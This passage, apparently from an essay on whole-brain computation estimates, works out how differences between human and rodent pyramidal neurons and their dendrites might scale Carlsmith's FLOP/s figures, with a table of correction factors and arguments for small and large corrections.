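gives 0, 1 and 0 when x is 0, 1 and 2, which is XOR. It takes about five operations, compared with one for the common activation function max(0, x). Both terms use the same x, so a program has to add up a neuron's thousands of inputs only once.

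Imitating the recorded curve of the dendritic calcium action potential more closely takes a comparison, a subtraction, a division and an exponential. If the exponential counts as ten operations, the total is 13. Doing this every millisecond for 13 billion neurons would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 17% of Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵.

Simulating the recorded dendritic curve adds a small but not always negligible amount of computation. The Izhikevich model, a simplified spiking neuron that Carlsmith treats as a reasonable default, also needs 13 FLOPs per millisecond, so adding the curve would double the computation for each neuron that has it. Even where the added computation is small, the curve might matter a great deal for what a network of neurons can learn.

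### From one neuron to the whole brain

A correction for human pyramidal neurons affects only their share of the total cost. If they account for a share s of the original estimate and each one really costs k times as much as assumed, the total rises by a factor of

1 + s(k − 1)

Carlsmith cites counts of about 86 billion neurons in the whole brain and 69 billion in the cerebellum. Nearly all of the remaining 17 billion are in the cerebral cortex. If about three-quarters of those are pyramidal cells, there are 13 billion, or 15% of the brain's neurons. If the original estimate assigns the same amount of computation to every neuron, a tenfold correction for these cells multiplies the total by only 2.4. The 30% share of interneurons that Kanari and colleagues use for the human temporal cortex would lower the count to about 12 billion and the factor to 2.3.

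Weighting neurons by their synapses gives pyramidal cells a larger share, because most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which have few synapses each. At an average of 15,000 synapses per cell, 13 billion pyramidal neurons would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. This is twice the low end of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, so either that low end or the average of 15,000 must be wrong. The table uses two higher totals for the whole brain, the top of Carlsmith's range and a count of 2.4 × 10¹⁴ from an estimate in the same review.

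| Division of the original cost | Share of pyramidal cells | Total if they cost 2.1 times as much | Total if they cost 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among neurons | 15% | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| By synapses, 10¹⁵ in the brain | 20% | 1.2 times | 2.8 times |
| By synapses, 2.4 × 10¹⁴ in the brain | 81% | 1.9 times | 8.3 times |

These calculations are illustrative and don't estimate the true correction. The 2.1 is a ratio of dendritic lengths in layer 2/3, which may not hold for other pyramidal cells, and the 10 is an assumption. An estimate that already uses human synapse counts and assigns computation only to synaptic events would need neither number.

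The assumption that all neurons require the same amount of computation also inflates the estimate based on the rat network. The figure of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s comes from applying a network built for a large cortical neuron with more than a thousand inputs to every neuron, including cerebellar granule cells. Applying the network only to the 13 billion pyramidal cells gives 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about eight times less, though other neurons would add something. A tenfold increase to account for human dendrites would bring the total back to roughly the original figure.

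### Arguments for a large and a small correction

The best case for a large correction is that several differences between human and rodent neurons all suggest a higher estimate. Human neurons have longer dendrites and stronger synapses, their models support more independent NMDA spikes, and artificial networks predict their output less accurately. They may also produce a calcium spike that rodent cortical models lack. If dendritic events matter for learning as well as for immediate output, a model that only predicts spikes would miss part of what they do. Carlsmith cites recordings in living animals in which dendritic spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes at the soma. If human dendrites are equally active and more independent, imitating a human neuron accurately might require a much larger network. Pyramidal cells may have most of the brain's synapses, in which case including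 other neurons would reduce the correction only slightly.

However, human neurons receive only slightly more synapses than mouse neurons, their NMDA spikes may be harder to trigger, and most of the difference in FCI depends on the synapse settings. A human neuron could even be easier to approximate, because distant inputs only weakly influence the soma, and a model could leave out dendritic events that rarely affect the neuron's output.

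Simple models also perform well when the target is less strict. In one study that Carlsmith lists, a model with a single nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree predicted the voltage of a simulated layer 2/3 neuron with more than 90% accuracy when the input resembled that in a living brain. Matching the brain's performance might not require accurate models of single neurons. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

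The case for a small correction to these estimates is stronger than the case for a larger one. The evidence for extra complexity comes mostly from models with disputed synapse settings. It shows that human neurons are harder to predict, but it doesn't show that the brain's abilities depend on the details that make them harder to predict. A larger correction remains possible because nobody has measured how a human neuron responds to natural input across its whole dendritic tree.

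### Comparison with the spread of estimates

If the total were 2.4 times as large, an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would rise to 2.4 × 10¹⁵. The highest figure in the table would raise it to 8.3 × 10¹⁵. Both are well inside Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Estimates from other researchers vary even more. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10⁴³ for one that tracks individual molecules. The consensus among participants at a workshop on brain emulation was between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵.

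The choice of how to run the simulation can change the estimate more than the species of the neuron does. Counting one FLOP per synapse every millisecond, instead of one per arriving spike, raises Carlsmith's estimate for synaptic transmission from 10¹³–10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ FLOP/s, an increase of at least 1,000 times. For human dendrites to have a 1,000-fold effect, each cortical pyramidal cell would have to need about 6,600 times as much computation as assumed if all neurons count equally, or about 1,200 times as much with the highest synapse-based share in the table. No measured difference between human and rodent dendrites is nearly that large.
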